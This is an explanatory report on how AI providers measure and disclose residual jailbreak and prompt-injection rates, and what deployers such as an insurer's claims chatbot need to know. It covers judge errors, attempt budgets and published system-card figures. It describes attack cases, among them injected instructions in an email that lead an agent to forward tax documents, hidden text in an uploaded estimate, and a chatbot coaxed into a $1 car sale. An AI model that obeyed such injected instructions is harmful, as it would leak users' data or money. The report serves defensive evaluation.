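# What AI providers should tell deployers about a model's remaining jailbreak rate

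## Providers, deployers and the jailbreaks that remain after safety work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and draws out content or actions the model should refuse. The companies that train AI models work hard to prevent jailbreaks, and some recent models are far harder to jailbreak than their predecessors. But all the leading models can still be jailbroken, and businesses that build products on them inherit that weakness.

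A provider is a company that trains a model and offers it to others, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product. (EU law calls such a business a "downstream provider" and uses "deployer" for whoever uses the finished system.) For example, an insurer might want a chatbot on its website. Customers will ask it what their policy covers, upload repair estimates and doctors' bills, and check the progress of their claims. To report on a claim, the chatbot needs access to the claims records, which hold addresses, bank details and a fair amount of medical history. The insurer plans to rent a model rather than train one, and it wants to know how often users' messages can make that model misbehave.

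### Who controls which safeguard

The insurer's chatbot involves four parties: the provider, the cloud platform through which many businesses buy access to models, the insurer, and the customer using the chatbot (the end user). The first three each control some of the safeguards, which are all the measures meant to stop misuse.

Providers run many of the safeguards against jailbreaks. Anthropic, describing its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, listed safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Safety training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it looks dangerous. A provider can also sell one model with different sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model.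 Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A jailbreak rate therefore always describes a model together with the safeguards that were running during the test.

The cloud platform may add filters of its own. Microsoft applies default filters to nearly all the models it hosts, covering hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attacks in the user's prompt, and a deployer can adjust them for each deployment. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, which includes switching the filters off, and Microsoft no longer accepts new customers into that category. InfoQ (2026) reported that even when a business uses Claude through Microsoft's cloud, automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic also announced that it would require 30-day retention of all traffic on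 its most capable class of models, on other companies' platforms as well as its own. An insurer with medical bills in its chat logs has to consider this review and retention before it considers a model's jailbreak rate.

The insurer does the rest. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any customer's message), decides which records and tools the chatbot can reach, adds filters if it wants them, and keeps the logs. According to Microsoft's guidance, a buyer has the least of this work to do when it buys finished software, and more when it builds more of the system itself.

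The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) works through a case very close to the insurer's. An attack gets a customer chatbot past its guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, the document that accompanies a model. The platform is responsible for isolating one customer's systems from another's. The application developer is responsible for filters and limits on data access, and the organisation running the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could see. The insurer is both the developer and the organisation running the chatbot. The aim is to have exactly one accountable party per component, so that the provider cannot blame the configuration while the application team blames the model.

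This division is sensible, but its parts depend on each other. The insurer's filters have to catch what the model lets through, and the insurer cannot judge how strong the filters need to be without knowing how much gets through. "Documenting known weaknesses" could mean reporting a measured rate or writing a paragraph warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

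In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. CoSAI cites a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The insurer's customer might coax its chatbot into confirming cover that the policy excludes, or into reading out a neighbour's claim.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows those instructions against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent to summarise unread email. One of the emails contains instructions to forward tax documents to the attacker, and the agent follows them. At the insurer, a customer could upload a repair estimate without knowing that the garage has put hidden text in it.

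The weakness lies in how language models handle text. A model predicts the next small piece of text from everything before it, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an order and another as mere information. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts this with databases, where programmers can force the system to treat a customer's input as data and never as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the flaw in language models may never have an equivalent cure. (The terminology is loose here. David C calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection, and some security writers use "prompt injection" for attacks typed straight into the chat as well. A deployer who reads a figure for prompt injection should check which kind the testers tried.)

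The insurer needs different defences against the two attacks. It can suspend the account of a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak the chatbot. Suspending the customer with the doctored repair estimate would achieve nothing, because that customer did nothing wrong and the garage has no account. Filters that look for dangerous subjects also do little against injection, because "send this file to that address" is an ordinary request in most offices.

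The possible damage also depends on which tools the insurer has connected to the chatbot. David C argues that once a model can call tools, an injection can have any impact that giving the attacker direct access to those tools could have. An attacker could do very little with a chatbot that can only quote the policy handbook, but could steal a payout through one that can change the receiving bank account. A low jailbreak rate is therefore poor evidence of safety against injection, and the insurer needs separate figures for jailbreaks and injections.

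### Why some rate always remains

Providers are fairly open about the limits of their safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for over two weeks after a report of a jailbreak led to a US government order. Anthropic announced the model's return in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow but harmful ones. OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

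A provider has an interest in lowering expectations, so it helps that outsiders also find that jailbreaks remain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked leading models for two years and broke every one it tried. 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty business, counted 130, then 91, then 11 working bypasses on successive Anthropic releases. Some of that fall is surely progress, but the last model had been out for only a day, so part of the fall may reflect a shorter search.

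NIST, the US standards institute, reports that its scientist Apostol Vassilev has proved that conventional security models can never make AI completely unassailable. This rules out a guarantee of zero jailbreaks, but the remaining rate could still be one in ten or one in a million, and the insurer would treat AI models with those two rates very differently.

Part of the reason is that a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests, because some of them look a lot like harmful ones. This is usually called over-refusal. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to block many requests that were probably innocent, and called the extra strictness a "safety margin". After the June report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless coding work more often. The insurer faces the same trade-off.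 A filter strict enough to stop every suspicious question about somebody else's claim will also block a widow's question about her late husband's policy.

Attackers also learn. Davies said that each time defenders made progress, the team came up with more sophisticated attacks. A jailbreak rate therefore reflects only the attacks that existed when the provider measured it.

### How often, how hard, how harmful

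People who call a model "easy to jailbreak" may mean that attacks on it often succeed, that a successful attack takes little effort, or that a successful attack lets the attacker do a lot of harm. These three properties are less closely related than one might expect.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a given test that produce a response judged to break the rules. The residual jailbreak rate is the attack success rate that remains once the provider's safeguards are in place, under stated test conditions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that an outside partner had sent the model harmful cyberattack requests, one message at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none of the requests.

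That zero covers only known tricks in single messages, but a deployer could easily read it as "unbreakable". In the same announcement, Anthropic disclosed that skilled testers at the UK AI Security Institute, who could experiment during a brief testing window, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Davies tried to measure effort by the time the team needed to break a model. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. Times also varied within a single model, from around 10 minutes for some harmful content to around five hours for requests about biological misuse. Davies rightly calls time a "pretty rough metric". The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10-minute figure leaves out the work of inventing the attack.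 Still, the gap between subjects should worry the insurer, because providers have concentrated their effort on a few catastrophic uses, and people are unlikely to ask an insurance chatbot about pathogens.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that separates harm from effort. Two of its criteria cover how far the jailbreak goes beyond tools the attacker already has and how many different tasks it works on. The other two cover how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack and how easily someone could get hold of it. The distinction is useful for judging the jailbreak behind the June suspension, which got past the safeguards and in one case led the model to write code demonstrating how to exploit a software flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's assessment is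 right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no additional capability.

The insurer would need a different scale. Anthropic says it does not intend to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because they are not a cybersecurity risk. It also puts fraud and scams outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of what those leave out. If the insurer's system prompt contains an instruction to approve windscreen claims below a certain sum without an inspection, extracting that instruction would not register on a scale for cyberattacks. But customers who knew the limit could make false claims below it, and the insurer would pay them.

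### What the insurer has to decide

Before launch, whoever builds the chatbot has to settle at least four things that depend on these quantities.

- Which model to use. This takes success rates and effort figures from comparable tests, preferably on misuse that resembles the insurer's own.
- What filters to add, and how strict to make them. The answer depends on how much gets through the provider's safeguards, and on how many honest customers the insurer is willing to turn away.
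- Which tools to connect. Showing a logged-in customer the state of one claim is a much smaller risk than letting the chatbot search all claims or alter payment details. David C recommends fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do, and suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.
- What to promise customers. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated its bereavement policy. No attack was involved, and the airline still answered for what the chatbot told the customer.

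Deployers would naturally look for the figures in the document that a provider publishes with its model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the original form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) to help people choosing a model compare candidates on fairness as well as performance. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), lists the card's nine headings, which include intended use, metrics, training data, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations, but none about deliberate attack. The leading providers now publish much longer system cards, which report on tests of the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's card of November 2026, as the commentator Mowshowitz describes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards, prompt injection, alignment and the welfare of the model itself. Even a long card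 may not give the number a deployer wants. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is useful, but it describes harm, and the insurer cannot derive a frequency from it.

Should providers give deployers measured figures for the jailbreaks that remain, when attackers can read them too? If so, how must providers run the tests and report the results so that the insurer can compare two models and trust the comparison?

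## How a jailbreak rate is measured and why two rates can rarely be compared

Suppose the insurer is choosing between two models whose providers report attack success rates of 2% and 6%. The 2% model may only have faced an easier test, so the rates alone don't show that it is harder to jailbreak. To produce a rate, a tester has to choose harmful requests and attacks, decide how many tries each attack gets, fix the model's settings, choose a judge, and combine the judge's verdicts into one percentage. Two careful testers who choose differently can get very different rates from the same model.

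Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual formula. In slightly simpler notation it is:

ASR(k) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of harmful requests in the test, and k is the number of tries the attacker gets at each one. The term sᵢ is 1 if the judge counts at least one of the k responses to request i as a success, and 0 otherwise. If at least one try succeeds on 30 of 200 requests, the rate is 15%, regardless of how many tries succeeded on each of those 30. The rate is therefore usually a share of requests, although its name could be read as meaning a share of attacks. The two measures are the same only when each request gets a single try.

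Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when it makes sense to compare two jailbreak rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. They consider a comparison sound if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own quantity (measurement validity). They give the analogy of a drug trial, where it would make no sense to compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one, however many patients were enrolled. To meet the first condition, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, what range of requests the test represents, and what the attacker may know and do. They found that published studies often leave these details vague, and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation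 of the rate.

### The requests and the attacks

Some lists of harmful requests contain requests that are not harmful, which can make a test wrong even before any jailbreak is used. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A chatbot that answers the dating question is working properly, but its answer would count as a safety failure in this test. When Chu's team made the 160 requests without a jailbreak, they recorded models as failing on 31% to 52% of them, and on as many as 94% in some categories. Chouldechova's team also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly fine in two.

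The baseline unsafe rate is how often a model gives rule-breaking responses to plainly worded harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps it separate from the rate under attack, and deployers should too. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, put 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B both complied with 1.8% of the plain requests, but their rates under attack were 9.4% and 12.6%. The smallest model's rate rose from 11.8% to 70.8%. The models ranked in almost the same order on the plain requests as under attack, so a baseline rate has some use for comparing models. But a provider that published its 1.8% as a jailbreak rate would understate the rate under attack at least fivefold.

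A jailbreak rate also depends on the subject of the requests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a single model, the computing power an attacker needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment at the high end and cybercrime at the low end. A tester can therefore lower a model's overall rate just by including more requests about harassment.

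The requests on a test list may also differ from what people type. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two standard lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chats. On a scale of textual similarity, the lists scored about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real messages. Kaur rightly notes that most real chats are innocent, so the gap does not show how close the lists come to what attackers write. Even so, a rate based on requests about weapons and malware is weak evidence about the insurer's attackers, who mostly want approved claims and other people's files.

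The choice of attacks can reverse which of two models looks safer. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 published attacks against five models, using the same 200 requests. One attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 96.0% of the requests and against the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 84.5%. Another succeeded on 54.5% for GPT-4o and 96.0% for Llama. Neither model is current, but the problem is not limited to old models. A provider that tests with one or two attacks measures only its model's resistance to those attacks, and a rival model may look better or worse just because it is weak to different ones.

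Two tests of the same attack can give different rates, because most automated attacks have adjustable settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack with 36 combinations of settings against the model Mistral-7B, on 100 harmful requests. The best combination succeeded on 81% of the requests, and the average over all 36 was 15.9%. For every request, at least one combination worked. From this one experiment, a researcher promoting the attack could truthfully report 81%, a provider defending the model could report 16%, and a worried deployer could report 100%.

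Maple and colleagues propose publishing two measures beside the usual rate. The variant sensitivity measure is the gap between the best and the average rate, divided by the best:

(81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.80

A value near 0 means the settings hardly matter, and a value near 1 means the headline rate comes from an unusually good combination. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one combination broke. With a different attack on the same model, the best combination broke 69% of requests, and union coverage was 88%. On the tougher Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the first attack's 36 combinations broke 17%, and union coverage was 43%.

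Both measures are easy to calculate once somebody has run the tests, and they would show if a provider had quoted only its most flattering configuration. Union coverage is harder to interpret, though, because an attacker who runs 36 combinations also gets 36 tries at each request, and running the best combination 36 times might have produced some of the extra successes.

### The number of tries

The attempt budget, or number of tries, explains the most striking case in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for their own new attack and 31% for an established one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. But for each request, the new attack collected eight responses under each of 49 model settings, 392 in total, and a scoring program then picked the most promising one for the judge. The established attack went through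 500 steps of preparation and then got one response.

Tries add up fast. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack succeeds on 1% of independent attempts (p = 1%) and each prompt gets 392 attempts (k = 392), it would score 98%, which is higher than the 89% that Huang and colleagues reported.

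The word "independently" matters here because two models with the same 1% jailbreak rate can fail in different ways. Model A might comply with any harmful request 1% of the time, at random, while Model B might always comply with the same 1% of requests and never with the rest.

| Tries at each request | Model A's rate | Model B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
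| 392 | 98% | 1% |

A single-try test cannot tell these models apart, yet they need different defences. If the insurer builds on model A, it should cut off customers who keep trying, because most of the danger comes from repeated attempts. Cutting people off would do little with model B, because anyone who finds a request that works gets an answer on the first try. A filter for those requests would help if the insurer knew which they were. If the provider publishes only a single-try rate, the insurer cannot tell which defence it needs.

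Real models fall somewhere between the two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore assumes each request has its own unknown chance of jailbreaking the model, and describes those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a difference like the one between A and B within a single model, Llama 2, when they varied its temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are. The single-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the very highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others became less likely to work, so the average hardly moved. The model behaved more like B at low temperatures and became more like A as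 the temperature rose.

Asking repeatedly can often get a model to comply even without a jailbreak. The same team put Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu's team had tested on that model reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, and the list has the defects described above. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with the same model at an ordinary temperature and a different list. The model refused all 50 plain requests when asked once, but when they asked 100 times each, the stricter of their judges found at least one success on half of them.

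The obvious remedy is to give every attack the same budget. He and colleagues define ASR@B as the share of requests that an attack breaks within B calls to the target model, and they plot it for every B from 1 to 100. They count calls because every attack has to make them, providers limit them and watch them for suspicious patterns, and an outsider can count them exactly. They found that the ranking of the attacks depended on the budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an elaborate attack broke 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for a simple one. Within 100 calls, the simple attack broke 96.0% and the elaborate one 91.5%.

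Both rankings are valid. Five calls reasonably represents a customer whose account the insurer will soon suspend, while 100 calls is closer to someone with a script and a supply of email addresses. The curve covers both cases and would also make the difference between models A and B easy to see.

A call is still a crude unit of effort, because some attacks do a lot of computing between calls. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured effort in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. They ran three attacks against ten models, with up to ten tries at each request, and plotted the success rate against the computing used. They also recorded how much computing an attack needed to succeed on half the requests. One comparison was between a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version of it with extra safety training. An attack that used little computing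 ended with similar success rates on the two, 86% and 83%, but needed about 16% more computing to succeed on half the requests against the safety-trained version. The attack that used the most computing succeeded more often against the safety-trained version, at 67% compared with 36%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also report that the more compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much computing to break half the requests on a seven-billion-parameter model as on a half-billion-parameter one. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, because the larger model is about 15 times the size and each step of the attack involves running it. They acknowledge that they tested no attacks tailored to a model's defences and no leading closed models. Outsiders cannot count the operations for those closed models, as He and colleagues point out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort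 in a more practical unit, the dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. The insurer's attackers are mostly people typing on their phones, and for them the number of tries is probably the best of the three units.

### The settings and the judge

Temperature is one of several settings that can differ between two tests of nominally the same model. Pal ran compressed versions of the smaller models on a rented graphics chip and reached most of the larger ones through a gateway that chooses the host for each request. Each model kept its own default settings, so the randomness of the responses differed from model to model, and one model ran with none. Pal acknowledges that the study therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how it was run. Pal also sent identical jailbreaks through connections in five cities and detected no effect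 of location, although the test could not have detected a shift of less than about five points in any one city.

The choice of judge can change a rate more than all of this. Nguyen and colleagues had three judges score the responses of three models to eight attacks. One family of attacks scored 96.0% with a judge that only checks for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with an AI model following a detailed scoring guide. When the researchers read the 50 responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. On a different attack, the classifier found no successes while the AI judge found 37.3%, so the classifier was not consistently the more lenient of the two.

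Jailbreak rates are hard to compare partly because judges use different definitions of success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) documents for six popular ones. Judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false alarm. Three general AI models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Swapping one of these three models for another could change a provider's reported rate about tenfold.

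If the tester knows how often a judge errs, there is a standard correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes it from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to AI judges. The observed rate has two parts, the real successes that the judge catches and the harmless responses that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

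Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

A hypothetical judge misses 20% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. It flags 12% of one model's responses and 6% of another's, so the first model's jailbreak rate appears to be twice the second's. Correcting for the judge's errors gives rates of (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%, and (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 1.3%, so the first model's rate is actually seven times the second's. Of the 60 responses flagged per 1,000 from the second model, about 49 were harmless.

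The example also shows that the correction is sensitive to small changes in the false alarm rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the second model's corrected rate would be zero. Pal found the same problem in real data. A false alarm rate above about 1.8% would account for every apparent success against the best models on plain requests, and judges of that type raise false alarms about 12% of the time on the judge's own validation data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A model's published rate depends more on the judge's false alarms when its safeguards are better.

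The correction can also mislead if a tester measures the judge's error rates on one model and reuses them on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one model the judge misses more jailbreaks than it wrongly counts, and on the other it does the reverse, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Judges' errors do seem to differ between models in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that do well on one model's responses do worse on other models' responses and under attack. Pal had a person recheck a tenth of the responses and found that the judge agreed with the person less often on models with higher rates. A provider should therefore have people label a sample of responses for each model and each attack it tests.

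A judge's false alarms add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks, then over 100 tries at one request it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success, even if the model never gave a harmful response. This may have happened in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 repetitions. The judge that looks for refusal phrases reported success on all 50 requests, twice as many as the AI judge, and some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic.

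### Turning verdicts into a percentage

A tester who has judged several responses to each request can report the share of responses that broke the rules, the share of requests that produced at least one such response, or the share of requests for which every response broke the rules. These figures can differ enormously. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, which reports 4 harmful outcomes in 328 prompts but uses five responses to each prompt, so a reader cannot work out how often an individual response was harmful.

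*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) argues that a jailbreak should count as a success only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. In tests with four attacks, five models and two judges, requiring ten unanimous verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every combination tested. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate stayed the same.

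A jailbreak that works every time can be passed around and used by people with no skill, so the insurer would want to hear about it before one that works on every tenth attempt. But the unanimity rule is a poor way to measure this consistency when the judge itself is erratic. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response nine times out of ten, the chance that it does so ten times running is only 35%, so the rule would throw out most real successes along with the false alarms. The paper's results are consistent with this. With the judge's temperature at zero, so that it always gives the same verdict on the same response, the rule made no difference. At a temperature of 1, it lowered rates by 15 to 54 points. (The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as inflation, but the results show a drop from 86% to 32%.) Setting the judge's temperature to zero is a simpler fix. The numbers are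 also rough, because some of the comparisons rest on only ten requests, where a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten points.

For the insurer, one successful jailbreak can be enough to cause harm. If the chatbot reveals a stranger's medical history once in ten attempts, the nine refusals do not undo the disclosure.

### When the tester finds nothing

If a tester sees no successful jailbreaks in n independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

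Even if none of AdvBench's 520 requests succeeds, the true jailbreak rate could be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, more than any of the eight test suites in the study contains. At a rate of 0.57%, an insurer's chatbot that receives a thousand hostile messages a month would be jailbroken five or six times in that month.

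Showing that two models have different jailbreak rates takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 requests per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. If the tester uses AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. The insurer's two candidates, at 2% and 6%, may be no easier to tell apart. If each provider tried 100 requests, the difference is two successful jailbreaks against six, which could easily be luck.

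All of this assumes independent trials, and tests of AI models rarely consist of those. Many benchmarks contain families of similar requests, and many testers run the same scenario again and again. If a model handles a scenario well the first time, it will probably do so the fiftieth time, so the later runs add little. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

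Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

Suppose a provider runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and sees no success in 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.3%. But if the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.8%. If ρ is 0.5, they give about as much as 39, and the limit is nearly 8%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the rule of three is only an approximation, and recommends a model that handles the grouping directly, but the correlation does raise the limit.

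Kaur applies the same reasoning to human experts. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the previous reply, has made only one attempt. To get a second independent attempt, the tester has to start over, preferably with a different expert.

A jailbreak rate of zero also needs evidence that the test could have found a jailbreak. Kaur suggests running the same attacks on a model known to be breakable. If they fail there too, their failure against the new model is no evidence that it is safe. The attacks should also fail, at least most of the time, against a model with good safeguards, because attacks that work on every model can't be used to tell models apart. In the test behind Anthropic's zero rate for Fable 5, each request and its 30 jailbroken versions form a group of the kind described above, so the number of different requests matters more than the total number of messages.

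### Whether a rate outlives the model it came from

Providers replace their models every few months, so a deployer may be reading a jailbreak rate for an earlier version. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks carries over when the model is retrained.

A language model first learns from a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is called post-training. Chang and colleagues took 25 different collections of pretraining text. For each collection, they had three separately pretrained models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting state and the order of the text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order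 for each copy, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked on which models.

Jailbreaks succeeded on nearly the same prompts for two models from the same pretraining run, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for two models from different runs on identical text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed. The most effective of 91 ready-made attacks was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. When one attack led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed about 2% of the time on a model from the same run and about 25% of the time on a model from a different run.

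The text had more effect on how often a model broke than on which prompts broke it. The choice of text accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. When the researchers compared two collections of text by testing one model from each, they misidentified which collection led to the higher rate 23% of the time.

These models had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The judge also overcounted successful attacks, and an audit of its verdicts lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The main result held when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand, and it also appeared at two smaller model sizes. It is hard to check whether it holds for the largest models, because few organisations can afford to pretrain one several times for an experiment.

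If it does hold, the kind of update matters to the insurer. After an update that only repeats or adjusts the safety training, the old weak points have a fair chance of remaining. The study probably overstates that chance, because it changed only the order of the examples, while providers updating their safety training usually change the examples too. The old list of working attacks is a poor guide after a fresh pretraining run, and a test that concentrates on last year's best attack could miss this year's. The insurer cannot tell from a version number which kind of update it is getting, so it would have to ask the provider or wait for a new test.

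## What providers publish about jailbreaks today

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish attack success rates for recent models, which deployers can read before choosing one. Most of these rates are for prompt injection, and most are presented as comparisons between a new model and an older one from the same company. Some were measured on a version of the model that ordinary customers never receive.

### The published rates

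OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from two kinds of jailbreak test and explains the method behind each. The first used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, written by AI attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI published the share of these prompts that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In the second, AI attackers conversed with the model and changed tactics in response to its answers. OpenAI plotted how often the model gave no harmful help in any of n attempts, for different values of n. Subtracting these values from 1 gives roughly the curve that He and colleagues recommend, which shows how often at least one of n attempts succeeds.

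The fixed set probably exaggerates progress between models. The attackers wrote its prompts to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. A new model could score better just by having different weak points, as Chang and colleagues' separately pretrained models did. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. Those prompts show whether Astra can resist attacks it didn't train on, but they don't remove the bias against older models. The conversational test largely avoids this bias because its attackers adapt to the model they are attacking.

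In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These refusal rates correspond to attack success rates of 8.5% and 41%.

OpenAI tested prompt injection with its own automated attacker. The share of indirect attacks (those hidden in material the model reads) that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. Reporting the share resisted makes such large differences look small.

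The same habit hides a difference that matters more to the insurer, which may well prefer a cheaper model. 鲍 (Bao), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the system card for the two smaller GPT-6 models, gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. All three GPT-6 models look excellent on that scale. But if OpenAI used the same test throughout, injections succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against Luna. An insurer that bought Luna after reading only Astra's card would be relying on another model's figure.

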